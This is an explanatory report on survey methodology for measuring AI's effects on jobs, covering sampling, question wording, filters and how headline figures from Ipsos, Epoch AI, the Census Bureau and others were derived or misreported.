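# How reliable are worker self-reports for tracking AI's effects on jobs?

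## What is being measured, and with what?

Worker self-reports are people's answers to survey questions about whether they use AI at work, which of their tasks it now does, how much time it saves them, and whether they lost a job because of it. Pollsters, economists and government agencies have gathered many such answers since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, largely because official statistics contain so little about what happens inside a job. A payroll file may show that a clerk left in March, but not that a chatbot had been taking the clerk's calls since January. The clerk and the colleagues who stayed may know that. How far to trust their answers depends partly on the effect being measured, because AI can change a great deal about a job before anyone loses it.

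### From capability to job loss

Customer service representatives are a good example, since so much of their work is conversation and routine paperwork. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Customer Service Representatives*, puts their number at 2,666,000 in 2025. AI could lead to unemployment among them in roughly five steps. First, AI becomes able to do one of their tasks, such as explaining a bill. Second, some representatives or their employers start to use it, which is adoption. Third, AI does work that a person used to do, which is task displacement whether or not anyone loses hours or a job. Fourth, the employer may cut hours, hire less or change pay. Finally, some people's employment ends, and only this step is job loss.

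Any of these steps can happen without the next. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied the staged introduction of an AI assistant among 5,172 customer-support agents and found that it raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. A firm with that gain could handle the same volume of calls with about 13% fewer hours, shorten its queues or take on more customers, and the 15% figure alone isn't enough to tell which it would do. Less experienced agents got faster and better, while the most experienced got slightly faster and slightly worse, so two honest agents could give quite different accounts of what the tool did for them.

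Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, put the early steps into a formula. They write the productivity gain from generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) as

$$\sum_t \omega_t \, a_t \, g_t$$

where, for each task $t$, $\omega_t$ is the task's share of all work, $a_t$ is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and $g_t$ is the productivity gain for those who do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that handling complaints makes up 20% of representatives' work, that half of them use AI for it, and that AI makes those users 30% more productive at it. The occupation gains 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3%. With no adoption the gain is zero, however capable the AI. In the model, workers adopt only where the gain exceeds their own cost of adopting, and that cost can be high for reasons unrelated to capability, for instance when a task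 involves confidential data. The formula stops at productivity. It has no term for hiring or dismissal, which depend on what employers do with the gain.

An occupation can shrink without layoffs. BLS projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, between 2025 and 2035, as automated systems take over more of their tasks. It also expects about 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who move to other occupations or stop working. The projected decline is about 14,000 jobs a year, so employers as a group could manage all of it by leaving roughly one in twenty vacated jobs unfilled. No worker would then have a job loss to report. The people affected would be applicants who never got an interview and probably wouldn't know why.

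### Five kinds of evidence

Researchers track these steps with five main sources. The table shows what each source would contain for an imaginary call centre where a chatbot takes over billing questions.

| Source | Step it covers | What it would contain for the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure index | AI can do the task | A score for the occupation, identical before and after the chatbot arrives |
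| Usage logs | Adoption and task displacement, among users of one AI product | Conversations about bills, if the chatbot runs on that product |
| Worker survey | Adoption and task displacement; also hours, pay and job loss, if the questionnaire covers them | Representatives' answers that they now get fewer billing calls |
| Payroll and unemployment-insurance records | Pay and job loss, sometimes hours | Earnings and departures, with no mention of the chatbot |
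| Vacancy data | Hiring | Fewer advertisements for representatives, again with no mention of the chatbot |

An exposure index is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, from August 2026, combines five such scores. Three are theoretical, and two of those count a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. The other two scores come from observed use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. BLS ranks all occupations on each score and sorts them into four groups, from low to very high. It warns that the groups are not forecasts of employment, wages or productivity, or estimates of adoption or worker replacement. The groups are also relative, so if AI improved equally at every occupation's work, no occupation would change group. The theoretical scores assume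 AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, which is now a serious limitation.

Usage logs are records of conversations with an AI product, which the company sorts by type of task. They capture behaviour as it happens, so they don't rely on memory. Yin and Ogut (2026) point out in *Who Uses AI?* that the logs are informative about what active users do, but much less so about non-users or tasks that workers no longer do. The software that sorts the conversations also usually has only the text, not the user's occupation. A customer service representative who asks the AI to soften a reply to an angry customer may therefore look, in the log, like anyone else editing a letter.

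Surveys of workers include people who don't use AI, which is a large part of their value, but they have two gaps. First, people can report only the AI use they are aware of, and a customer service representative may not think of the suggested replies in help-desk software as AI. Second, surveys of workers leave out people who have lost a job and not found another. *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a write-up by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, of its July 2026 survey, covers 1,106 employed adults. Epoch AI cautions that task-level substitution "does not necessarily equal full worker displacement", and a sample made up only of employed people could not show such displacement. To study job loss, researchers have to ask different questions and include people who are out of work.

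Payroll records list a firm's employees and their pay. American employers also send quarterly earnings reports to their state's unemployment-insurance agency, and workers who lose their jobs can file claims there. These records don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI, but in most states the earnings reports leave out occupation, and none of the records show whether AI played a part in a departure. Vacancy data are counts of job advertisements, usually collected from the web, and can show an earlier step, when an employer stops recruiting. The number of advertisements is only a rough measure of the number of openings, since one advertisement can cover ten openings or none.

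### Occupations and tasks

To compare these sources, researchers need a common definition of a customer service representative. US federal agencies use the Standard Occupational Classification, which sorts all paid work into 867 detailed occupations. Customer service representatives have the code 43-4051, within the office and administrative support group (43). BLS's *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* distinguishes a job, which is the set of activities one person performs, from an occupation, which groups jobs with the same defining tasks. Household surveys generally yield less occupational detail than employer surveys because coders get only a brief description of the work and usually can't ask the respondent to clarify it.

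O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, is the standard reference for the tasks in each occupation. It has about 900 occupational profiles, which its staff compile using information from people who do the jobs, occupational experts, job postings and machine learning, among other sources.

The entry for representatives on O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, lists 13 tasks, including keeping records of complaints, refunding money, passing unresolved grievances to another department, and reviewing insurance policies to see whether they cover a loss. The insurance task is unlikely to apply to most representatives, since only about 12% of them work for insurance carriers and related businesses, according to BLS. The list describes the occupation as a whole, so it doesn't exactly match any one person's week.

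Bick and colleagues turned this material into a questionnaire. Respondents type in a job title and choose the matching occupation. They then see the ten most important work activities for that occupation (a shorter and plainer version of the task list), tick the ones they do, and mark those for which they regularly use AI. On average, people ticked 4.7 activities as part of their jobs. The website currently lists 14 activities for customer service representatives, so a questionnaire like this would leave out four. It would also miss anything new that representatives do because of AI, such as checking a chatbot's answers, until the database was updated to include it.

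### Who answers

Online surveys recruit people in one of two ways. For a probability-based panel, a polling organisation draws addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers most of the population, then invites the people it reaches to take surveys repeatedly. For an opt-in panel, people volunteer, often through advertisements or websites that offer rewards. In 2021, Pew Research Center compared three samples of each type, with about 5,000 adults in each, against 28 benchmarks from high-quality government data. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Some of the largest opt-in errors concerned work. Pew's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* reports that the opt-in samples understated the share of adults who had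 worked for pay in the previous week by 12 points, on average, and overstated the share receiving unemployment compensation by 10.

Much of the trouble comes from people who rush through surveys for the reward and tend to say yes. Mercer's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) put four trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% fell for at least one trap. Such respondents may do little harm to estimates of something common. But in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026, its vice president of methods, Courtney Kennedy, singles out rare behaviours as something opt-in polls get wrong, and losing a job to AI is so far fairly rare. If 2% of workers had truly lost a job to AI and 8% of a sample said yes to everything, the survey would show almost 10%. Some pollsters set traps on better panels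 too. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) uses a probability-based panel, and the polling firm Ipsos still removes anyone who claims to use a fictitious AI service.

Researchers usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the answers. If people without a degree are 30% of a sample of representatives but 60% of the occupation, each of their answers counts double and everyone else's counts for a little over half. Bick and colleagues rely heavily on weighting because their respondents come from a commercial opt-in panel. They set quotas for age, education, income and other traits, then weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey, the official household survey behind the US unemployment rate. More persuasively, their results are also close to official figures for things they didn't adjust for, such as earnings and job tenure, and their estimate of ChatGPT use is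 close to that of a survey that recruited people at random.

Still, weighting can't correct for a trait nobody measured. People who join online panels may be more interested in new software than others of the same age, education and occupation. In a review, the polling firm Langer Research (2026) concludes that such adjustments do not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate. Random recruitment has a similar problem because most people decline. Pew Research Center reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for one probability-based survey of 5,119 people, which accounts for people who declined the original invitation or later dropped out.

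### Change over time

If the number of customer service representatives falls, the cause might be AI or a recession. Economists try to separate the two with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a more affected group with the change in a less affected one. If employment falls by 6% among representatives and by 2% in occupations that AI hardly affects, the estimated effect of AI is a fall of 4 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI. If companies moved call centre jobs offshore but not hospital jobs, that assumption would fail, and the estimate would wrongly count the offshored jobs as an effect of AI. The result also depends on how researchers decide which occupations are more affected. Yin and Ogut ran the same analysis on 13.1 million observations from a US census survey, changing only which AI platform's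 logs they used to score occupations' exposure to AI, and the estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9.

A measure is reliable if asking again produces the same answer, and valid if the answer is true. Bick and colleagues asked their task questions in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Adoption rates by occupation in the November round correlated with those in the other three at about 0.80 to 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is decent evidence that the answers are reliable, at least for occupations as groups, but not that they are valid. If representatives don't realise in any round that the suggested replies on their screens come from AI, their reported adoption rate will be steady but too low. Testing validity requires a source outside the survey, such as payroll records or usage logs.

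Collecting more data reduces random error but not systematic bias. Random error comes from happening to interview some people and not others, and for Pew's 5,119 respondents it is about 1.6 points either way. Systematic bias pushes the answers in one direction. The opt-in samples that were 12 points off on employment had about 5,000 people each, and samples of five million recruited the same way would have been about as far off. Usage logs have the same problem at a much larger scale. Computer and mathematical occupations produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but hold 3.4% of American jobs. Yin and Ogut argue that additional conversations give a more precise picture of the platform's users without making that picture any closer to the workforce.

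A biased measure can still track change accurately if the bias stays constant. Bick and colleagues regard their adoption figures as a lower bound because people overlook AI inside other software, but the figures have risen since 2024, and that rise may well be accurate. Suppose 50% of representatives use AI this year and 60% next year, and in both years 10% of all representatives use it without noticing. The survey shows 40% and then 50%, so both levels are too low but the 10-point increase is correct. If the software company adds an "AI" label to the reply box between the two surveys and everybody notices, the survey shows 40% and then 60%, and half of that 20-point increase comes from the label.

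## What do workers say AI has done to their tasks?

In March 2026, roughly one in nine employed Americans said that AI had taken over parts of their own job. In July, one in five said that AI now did work they or their team used to give to someone else. Both results come from surveys that Ipsos ran for Epoch AI. In April, journalists reported that AI had already replaced work for 20% of full-time employees. That figure also comes from the March survey, but they applied it to the wrong group.

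### The March survey

Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,021 US adults from its probability-based panel in early March and asked some of them two questions about changes at work. The first was whether an AI service had taken over any part of their job that they previously handled themselves, and 20% said yes, 74% said no and 6% weren't sure. The second was whether they had started "new tasks at work that you wouldn't have done without AI services", and 15% said yes, 79% said no and 6% weren't sure.

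Both questions went only to the 719 respondents who had a job and had used an AI service in the past week. The press release, Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), correctly describes the 20% as one in five employed AI users.

Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) has higher figures from the same interviews because it counts only people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes, about half of the 719. Among them, AI had replaced existing tasks for 27% and led to new ones for 21%. The two sets of figures are consistent. For replaced tasks, this group accounts for about 14 of the 20 percentage points, so the other 6 must come from people who use AI mainly for personal purposes, about one in eight of whom said AI had replaced tasks.

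News coverage then dropped the condition about AI use. NBC News' *AI has replaced work for 20% of full-time employees in the U.S.* applied the figure to all full-time workers, as did Wilkins's *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work for 20 Percent* at the technology site Futurism. A smaller error was limiting the group to full-time workers, which the Ipsos table does not do. Nicholas Miailhe, an AI policy expert, told NBC News that when one in five workers report this, it is time to talk about a restructuring of the labour market.

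The share of all employed adults is lower, at about 11%. The Ipsos table omits the number of employed people in the March sample, but the July survey can be used to estimate it. According to Ipsos (2026), the firm screened 1,747 adults from the same panel in July and found 1,106 in work, or 63%. The same rate in March would mean about 1,280 employed people. The 719 AI users are 56% of that number, and 20% of 56% is 11%. Employment rates of 60% and 66% would give similar estimates of 12% and 11%.

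| Group in the March survey | People | AI now does parts of their job | Started new tasks because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, used AI in the past week at least as much for work as personally | 373 | 27% | 21% |
| Employed, used AI in the past week | 719 | 20% | 15% |
| All employed adults (estimate) | about 1,280 | about 11% | about 8% |

The bottom row counts everyone who never got the question as a "no". That is mostly reasonable for people who don't use AI, but not for a customer service representative whose employer has given the billing calls to a chatbot. A representative who doesn't use AI would not have seen the question, which was about work that AI does "for you" anyway. So the March survey covers the tasks that workers hand to AI much better than the tasks that employers take away from workers, which seem more likely to lead to job loss.

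Workers can also answer "yes" because of a small change. Epoch AI's example of a replaced task is an employee who has AI summarise a document instead of reading it. Epoch AI didn't collect detailed examples of real replaced tasks, so the 27% could include people who have handed over ten minutes of work a week and people who have handed over half their job. Some of the 27% were also among the 21% with new tasks. The reported overlap implies that about 16% of the heavier work users had only handed tasks over, 10% had only gained some and 11% had done both, while 63% reported neither.

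Verasight's *Most Americans say AI hasn't taken over the tasks they once did* reports a confusingly similar percentage for a question about life in general. In the summer of 2025, the polling firm asked 993 US adults whether there were "any tasks that AI now does for you" that they previously did themselves, and 22% said there were. Everyone answered, with or without a job, and having AI write a birthday message would count. The comparable share in the March 2026 survey, which asked about parts of a job, is about 7% of all adults.

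### Work that used to go to someone else

In July, Epoch AI and Ipsos asked employed adults which of ten common office activities from O*NET, such as maintaining records, analysing data and explaining products to customers, were a regular part of their job. For each activity a person ticked, the questionnaire (Ipsos, 2026) offered five answers, including doing the task without AI, using AI for part of it, and "AI now does most or all of this task instead of me". Unlike in March, people saw this question whether or not they had used AI recently.

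AI use varied a lot between tasks. Among people who design computer systems or software, 57% used AI for that task, compared with 46% for data analysis, 39% for reading work documents and 25% for maintaining records. AI did most or all of the work for only 10% of those who design systems or software, and for less than 7% of those who do each of the other nine tasks.

Those low numbers are partly a result of the questionnaire, which can pick up tasks that are moving to AI but tends to miss those that have moved completely. If a chatbot now explains every bill, a representative would probably not tick "explaining or providing information to customers" as a regular part of the job, and so would never reach the question about who does it.

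The headline finding in July came from a separate question about whether AI now handles all or nearly all of any task that respondents or their teams previously delegated to a coworker or contractor. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% said yes for at least one of the ten tasks. The most common was data analysis (7.1%), followed by reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%). These are percentages of all employed adults in the sample, so "one in five workers" is correct this time, with a sampling error of about 2.4 points either way.

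The 20% result counts people who used to hand out work, not the people who received it. Suppose a marketing team of five used to send its product descriptions to one freelance writer and now uses ChatGPT. All five could truthfully say yes, although only one person has lost work. A manager who stopped using twenty freelancers would count once. So the 20% can't be converted into an amount of work or a number of people who now have less of it.

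The July result on delegated work is also a little hard to square with the other July results. Fewer than 7% of people who analyse data said that AI does most or all of that task instead of them. Yet 7.1% of all respondents, including those who never analyse data, said that AI does most or all of the data analysis they or their team used to delegate. Both can be true if, for example, someone used to send the tedious part of an analysis to an assistant, and AI now does all of that part while the respondent still does the rest. But people may also be quicker to say that AI has replaced someone else's contribution than their own, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

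The 20% figures from the March and July surveys measure different things in different groups. In March, 20% of employed AI users said that AI did parts of their own job. In July, 20% of all employed adults said that it did work that once went to other people. The matching figures therefore don't show that nothing changed between March and July, and comparing 11% with 20% doesn't show that task displacement nearly doubled. Workers also put their chance of losing their job to AI at one in five, but that is a fear about the future, not a report of something that has happened.

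Comparisons over time should get easier. In October 2026, Ipsos interviewed 2,015 adults for the first round of a monthly tracker, in which Epoch AI plans to repeat the same core questions. The October results aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones, partly because Epoch AI changed some of the wording and the groups differ. In July, "work" meant the respondent's main paid job. In October it meant anything done to earn money, so a teacher who uses AI only for a weekend tutoring business would count as using it for work in October but not in July. Ipsos identified employed people in July by asking them at the start of the survey, but in October it relied on its profiles of panel members. Profiles can be out of date, so a person who lost a job in September may have received the questions for employed people in October.

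### Time saved

Employers are unlikely to cut hours or staff because of AI unless it saves a useful amount of time, and workers' reports on that are mixed. In the July survey, workers said that 37% of the tasks AI partly did took less time than before, as did 53% of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work. In both groups, roughly one in six tasks took longer. These are percentages of tasks, so a person who uses AI for four tasks counts four times.

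Handing more work to AI may have caused the rise from 37% to 53%, but Epoch AI points out two other possible explanations. People may hand over more when they are trying to save time, or AI may happen to be good at the tasks they hand over entirely. The slower tasks are also hard to interpret. Using the AI may take up the extra time, or people may be doing more of the task, or doing it better, now that they have help. Correcting AI's mistakes may not explain the extra time, since workers used 66% of outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between the amount of editing and the time saved.

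The polling company Gallup asked about kinds of activity instead of a list of tasks. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent AI users say they have spent less time searching and writing since they began using it at work, while most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. This is plausible, since people commonly use chatbots for searching and writing. But frequent users are a minority of employees, at 28% in Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees, which counted those who used AI at least a few times a week (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). That share was growing, so it was probably higher by November, when the time-use results came out.

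Two other large surveys asked workers how much time AI saved them. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults that summer, and 33% of the workers among them said that AI saved them at least an hour a week. Only 45% of workers used AI for work at least monthly, so that 33% amounts to nearly three-quarters of users. The 9% of workers who said they saved eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved, so the total depends heavily on how accurately they estimated. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about a third of recent users, rather than of all workers, said they completed tasks one to two hours faster.

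None of this shows that anyone lost hours or a job. Someone who saves eight hours a week and fills them with other work has the same contract and pay as before. That seems to be what usually happens, at least in Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers put most of the time they saved into other work (cited in Henseke 2026, *From Exposure to Adoption*). Workers who had lost a job and not found another would be missing from the results, since Ipsos put even the March questions about replaced tasks only to employed people.

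### Whether AI causes the changes

The American figures also call for caution because people who use AI may have jobs that were changing anyway. A company that gives its staff an AI assistant may also be reorganising its departments and installing new billing software, and its employees would report many changes to their tasks whatever the assistant did. Economists call this problem selection. When people are asked directly whether AI caused a change, as Epoch AI did, they have to separate the causes themselves.

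Henseke, a researcher at University College London, tried to separate them statistically using the European Working Conditions Survey. Its interviewers spoke face to face with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. About 24% of workers said the statement "Technology has removed some of your tasks" applied to them to a large extent or to some extent, and 34% said the same of "Technology has created new tasks for you".

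These questions went to all workers and cover tasks that an employer took away, which the March survey mostly missed. But "technology" could mean a warehouse scanner or a new payroll system. Only 12% of the workers used AI at work, so at least half of the 24% who reported losing tasks didn't use it. More Europeans reported new tasks than lost ones, while the reverse was true of American AI users. One possible reason is that the American question counted only new tasks that the person would not have done without AI.

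Henseke's analysis starts from groups instead of individuals. Each group consists of people in one country and one broad occupational category who use a computer at work, such as clerks in Poland. Henseke compares the share of each group who use AI with the share who report lost or new tasks. The calculation allows for the possibility that clerks' jobs are changing quickly everywhere, and that all jobs are changing quickly in Poland. But a group could still have high AI use *because* its work is changing. So Henseke uses only the part of each group's AI use that this quantity can predict:

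$$Z_{oc} = E_o \times \bar{A}_{c,-o}$$

Here $E_o$ is how exposed occupation $o$ is to generative AI, and $\bar{A}_{c,-o}$ is the average rate of AI use in country $c$, leaving out the group itself. The method is called a shift-share design.

AI use ranged from about a quarter of workers in Luxembourg to under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Suppose that in both countries, workers in highly exposed occupations report more lost tasks than workers in barely exposed ones. If AI is part of the reason, that gap should be larger in Luxembourg, where more of the exposed workers use it. If the gap is the same size in both countries, something else is probably responsible.

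Henseke found no clearly detectable effect of AI use on lost tasks or new ones. The method relies on the assumption that an occupation's exposure to AI affects its tasks only through the use of AI. That could easily be wrong, for instance if other office software spread fastest in the same occupations and countries. But that error would most likely make AI look responsible for changes it didn't cause, so it isn't a good explanation for the lack of a clear effect.

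A better reason for doubt is that the study could have missed a real effect. It covers 35 countries and about ten broad occupational categories, which leaves at most a few hundred groups to compare, and the answers about "technology" mix any effect of AI with the effects of other technologies. The result does fit an experiment by Dillon and colleagues, which Henseke also cites. Workers with access to Microsoft's Copilot spent less time on email, but the number and mix of their tasks didn't change. Both studies date from an early stage of AI adoption, though. About one worker in eight used AI at the time of the European interviews, and by early 2026 the share in the United States was 43%.

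## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

In autumn 2025, the share of American businesses that said they used AI jumped from about 10% to 17%, mainly because the US Census Bureau had reworded its question. Survey researchers call this a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording, its position in the questionnaire or how the survey introduces it.

### The Census Bureau's new question

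The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers about 1.2 million businesses, began asking in September 2023 whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, the Bureau replaced that phrase with "in any of its business functions". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), reported adoption had climbed gradually to about 10% under the old question and was 17% under the new one.

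Real growth in adoption can explain only a little of the seven-point difference. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, or about a third of a point a month. Even if two months passed between the last answers to the old wording and the first answers to the new one, growth would explain less than one point.

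The Bureau's interviews with businesses help explain the rest. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by the expense-management software company Ramp, quotes the Bureau's account of them. Some respondents thought the question didn't apply because they didn't see their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no but turned out to be using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

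The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the old question asked about using AI to produce goods or services, not for simple tasks like drafting emails. The new question also covers lighter uses, so the two figures measure different things, and the old question wasn't simply a mistake.

The increase also varied by industry. Among five large industries that Allen compared, professional services had the smallest relative increase, at 47% (10.6 points), and manufacturing had the largest, at 159% (7.5 points, from under 5% to about 12%). Manufacturers probably took "producing goods" to mean work on the factory floor and left out AI used in the sales office, whereas a consultancy that writes reports with AI is clearly using it to produce a service.

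### American and European firms

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries. Its questionnaire names eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition, and a firm counts as an AI user if it has adopted at least one of them for any purpose. Of the EU firms that use AI, 21% use it in production, 35% in marketing and sales, and 31% in organising business processes. On average, the share of European firms that use AI for any purpose is five times the share that use it in production.

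Economists writing for the St. Louis Fed used that relationship to estimate how many American firms used AI for any purpose. In early 2025, about 7% of firms used it to produce goods or services, and the European pattern implied that 34% used it for some purpose. But when the Census Bureau asked firms later that year whether they used AI in any business function, 17% said they did. By then, production use had reached 10%, so the European pattern implied 45.4%.

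The economists considered two explanations. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but dropping those firms from the American data makes little difference. The list of technologies is a more promising explanation. A manager who reads "speech recognition" may remember the software that transcribes the firm's calls, but may not think of it when asked a general question about AI. Two supplements to the Census survey, one with a longer list of technologies and one with a longer list of business functions, found higher adoption rates.

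Third, the projection may be wrong. It assumes that American firms split their AI use between production and other purposes the same way European firms do. Only Austria and Sweden had higher production use than the United States in early 2025, so there is little data at that end of the range. The new wording multiplied the American figure by 1.7, not by five. This increase is good evidence that the old question missed a lot of AI use, but weak evidence that the true figure is 34%.

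Wording is also only one reason adoption figures disagree. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) found estimates of the share of American businesses using AI in 2025 ranging from 9% to 78%. Much of the difference comes from how researchers count firms. In the Census survey's AI supplement of winter 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% with firms weighted by number of employees. That 14-point difference is twice the jump from the new wording, though the question was the same.

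All of these answers come from firms, where one person usually answers for the whole company. In late 2025, about one in ten of those people said they didn't know whether the business used AI. Workers know more about their own week, so there is no reason to expect the same seven-point effect in a survey of workers. But they can make the same kind of mistake. A customer service representative may not count softening an email with ChatGPT as using AI for the job, just as a manager may not count accounting as "producing goods or services."

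### What counts as AI

Worker surveys differ in what they tell people to count as AI. Bick and colleagues get their task data from the Real-Time Population Survey, a repeated online survey of American workers. The survey defines generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. In October 2026, Epoch AI told respondents that "AI service" meant consumer-facing generative AI products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

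In Pew Research Center's 2025 questionnaire, telephone interviewers explained that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) instead opens without a definition, asks people what type of AI first comes to mind, and later asks whether they ever use a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot.

A representative whose help-desk software suggests replies to customers could give different answers about using AI depending on the question's wording, even if every answer were honest and careful. The correct answer is no under Epoch AI's definition or Pew's 2026 chatbot question, because the software isn't a consumer product or a chatbot. It is probably yes under Pew's 2025 definition. Under Bick and colleagues' definition it is debatable, because the software creates text but the representative never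 types a prompt.

Pew's 2026 questionnaire handles hidden AI in household devices well. It first asks whether people have a thermostat, then explains that some thermostats use AI to learn heating patterns, gives Google Nest as an example, and asks whether theirs uses AI. A survey of workers could do the same with help-desk software, first asking whether it suggests replies and then explaining that this may be AI.

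An expert group convened by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, took the opposite approach. Its *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025) recommends that household surveys use one common definition and ask only about conscious use, where people know they are using AI. That would make countries easier to compare, but it would leave out the representative with the suggested replies, and perhaps also many of the people who never operate the software to which their employers have moved tasks.

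Randomised comparisons of these definitions appear to be rare, so it isn't clear how much the choice of definition matters. There is better evidence on how answers vary when different people are asked the same questions. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, added some of their questions to another online survey, which used a different panel, in December 2024. In that survey, 34% used ChatGPT, compared with 32% in their own, and no product's share differed by much more than two points. Both panels were commercial and online, though, so they could share biases.

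### How recently and how often

Answers also depend on the reference period, the stretch of time a question covers. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for their job, 35.2% of the same group had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day that week. Comparing "any use" in one survey with "use last week" in another would therefore produce a gap of more than five points even if the surveys were otherwise identical.

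Questions about frequency are harder to compare. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked "How often do you use AI at your workplace?" in its *AI Adoption Report* (2025). In November 2025, 23% used it daily and 55% used it at all, according to the 2026 report. Bick and colleagues found about half that share of daily users in the same month, and 41% who used AI at all.

Several differences could explain this. NORC asked about AI in general, not just generative AI. People who skip some days may still call themselves daily users, which a question about each day of the previous week would catch. Asking "how often" may also encourage people to say they use AI, because it assumes they do. The two surveys also recruited people differently, so we can't tell from the results how much each factor contributed. Sampling error is unlikely to be the explanation, since it would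 be roughly four points for a poll the size of NORC's.

Epoch AI's October 2026 survey made smaller, well-documented changes. It replaced "past week" with the clearer "past 7 days". Ipsos conducted the interviews from a Friday to a Sunday, so someone who took "past week" to mean "since Monday" would have left out the previous weekend. Epoch AI also shortened the scale for days of use to end at "5 or more days". Researchers can mostly correct for that by merging earlier answers of five days or more, as long as the shorter scale doesn't change which answers people choose.

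The third change replaced separate questions about who paid for each AI service people used for work with one overall question. Simple arithmetic can't correct for this, because asking about each service may remind people of subscriptions they would otherwise forget. Epoch AI warns that the changes may affect how people report their use, but doesn't estimate by how much.

### Lists and open questions

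Lists help people remember, but they can also let people pick a vague answer when they're unsure. In its June 2024 pilot, the Real-Time Population Survey asked people to choose their industry from a list, and too many chose "Other Services", apparently because they weren't sure. The industry shares correlated with official figures at only 0.74. The survey then asked anyone who chose that option to describe their employer's business in their own words, and offered them the closest matching industries. In the next two surveys, the correlation was 0.89. This wasn't a randomised experiment, but the official figures are a fairly solid benchmark.

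An open question doesn't suggest answers, but people may leave out things they would have recognised on a list. Researchers who survey laid-off workers face the same choice, since a list of causes that includes AI may prompt some workers to blame it.

### Question order and filters

In the clearest experiment on worker surveys, Bick and colleagues randomly divided their August 2025 respondents into two groups. The first group got the original order, which asked whether they had heard of generative AI and then asked only those who had whether they used it. The survey asked the second group straight away whether they used it. It then asked those who didn't why not, and one of the possible answers was that they had never heard of it.

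In the first group, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the second. Among people who said they had, about the same share in each group used it, so the original question order had missed users as well as non-users. The pattern was similar for use at work and at home. The researchers suggest that some people may have guessed they could avoid further questions by saying they hadn't heard of generative AI.

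Correcting for this raised the researchers' 2024 estimates of AI use by about 5 to 6 points. That is large compared with the 9.7-point rise in use at work they measured between November 2024 and November 2025. Switching to the new order without correcting the older figures would have made adoption seem to grow by about 15 points.

The question about having heard of AI worked as a filter, which sends only some people on to the next question. Pew's 2026 survey used two filters, asking only people who ever use a chatbot and have a paid job whether they use chatbots for tasks at work. The representative with the suggested replies would not be asked that question. Similarly, in March, Epoch AI did not ask people who hadn't used AI in the past week about replaced tasks.

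Pew also reverses the order of the main options for some respondents on questions such as whether AI's effect on society will be positive or negative, and it records which version each person saw. This balances out any tendency to pick the first option and lets researchers measure it. It doesn't help with filters, or with a word that everyone in the sample misunderstands in the same way.

### Repairing a broken series

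When a survey changes its wording, earlier and later results can't be compared directly. The best fix is to give each version to a random half of the sample at the same time, so that any systematic difference between the halves comes from the wording. Bick and colleagues did this in August 2025. They gave more weight to AI users in the group with the original order until that group's rates of AI use matched the other's, then applied the same adjustment to all of the 2024 surveys, which had used the original order.

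This correction works only if the original order hid as many users in 2024 as in 2025. As evidence, the researchers note that the share who had heard of generative AI under that order was almost the same in August 2024 (79.4%) as a year later (79.6%). That is reassuring but slightly odd, because ChatGPT's audience grew a great deal over that year, so true awareness probably rose. If so, the original order hid more people in 2025 than in 2024, the correction for 2024 is too large, and adoption grew somewhat faster than the corrected series suggests.

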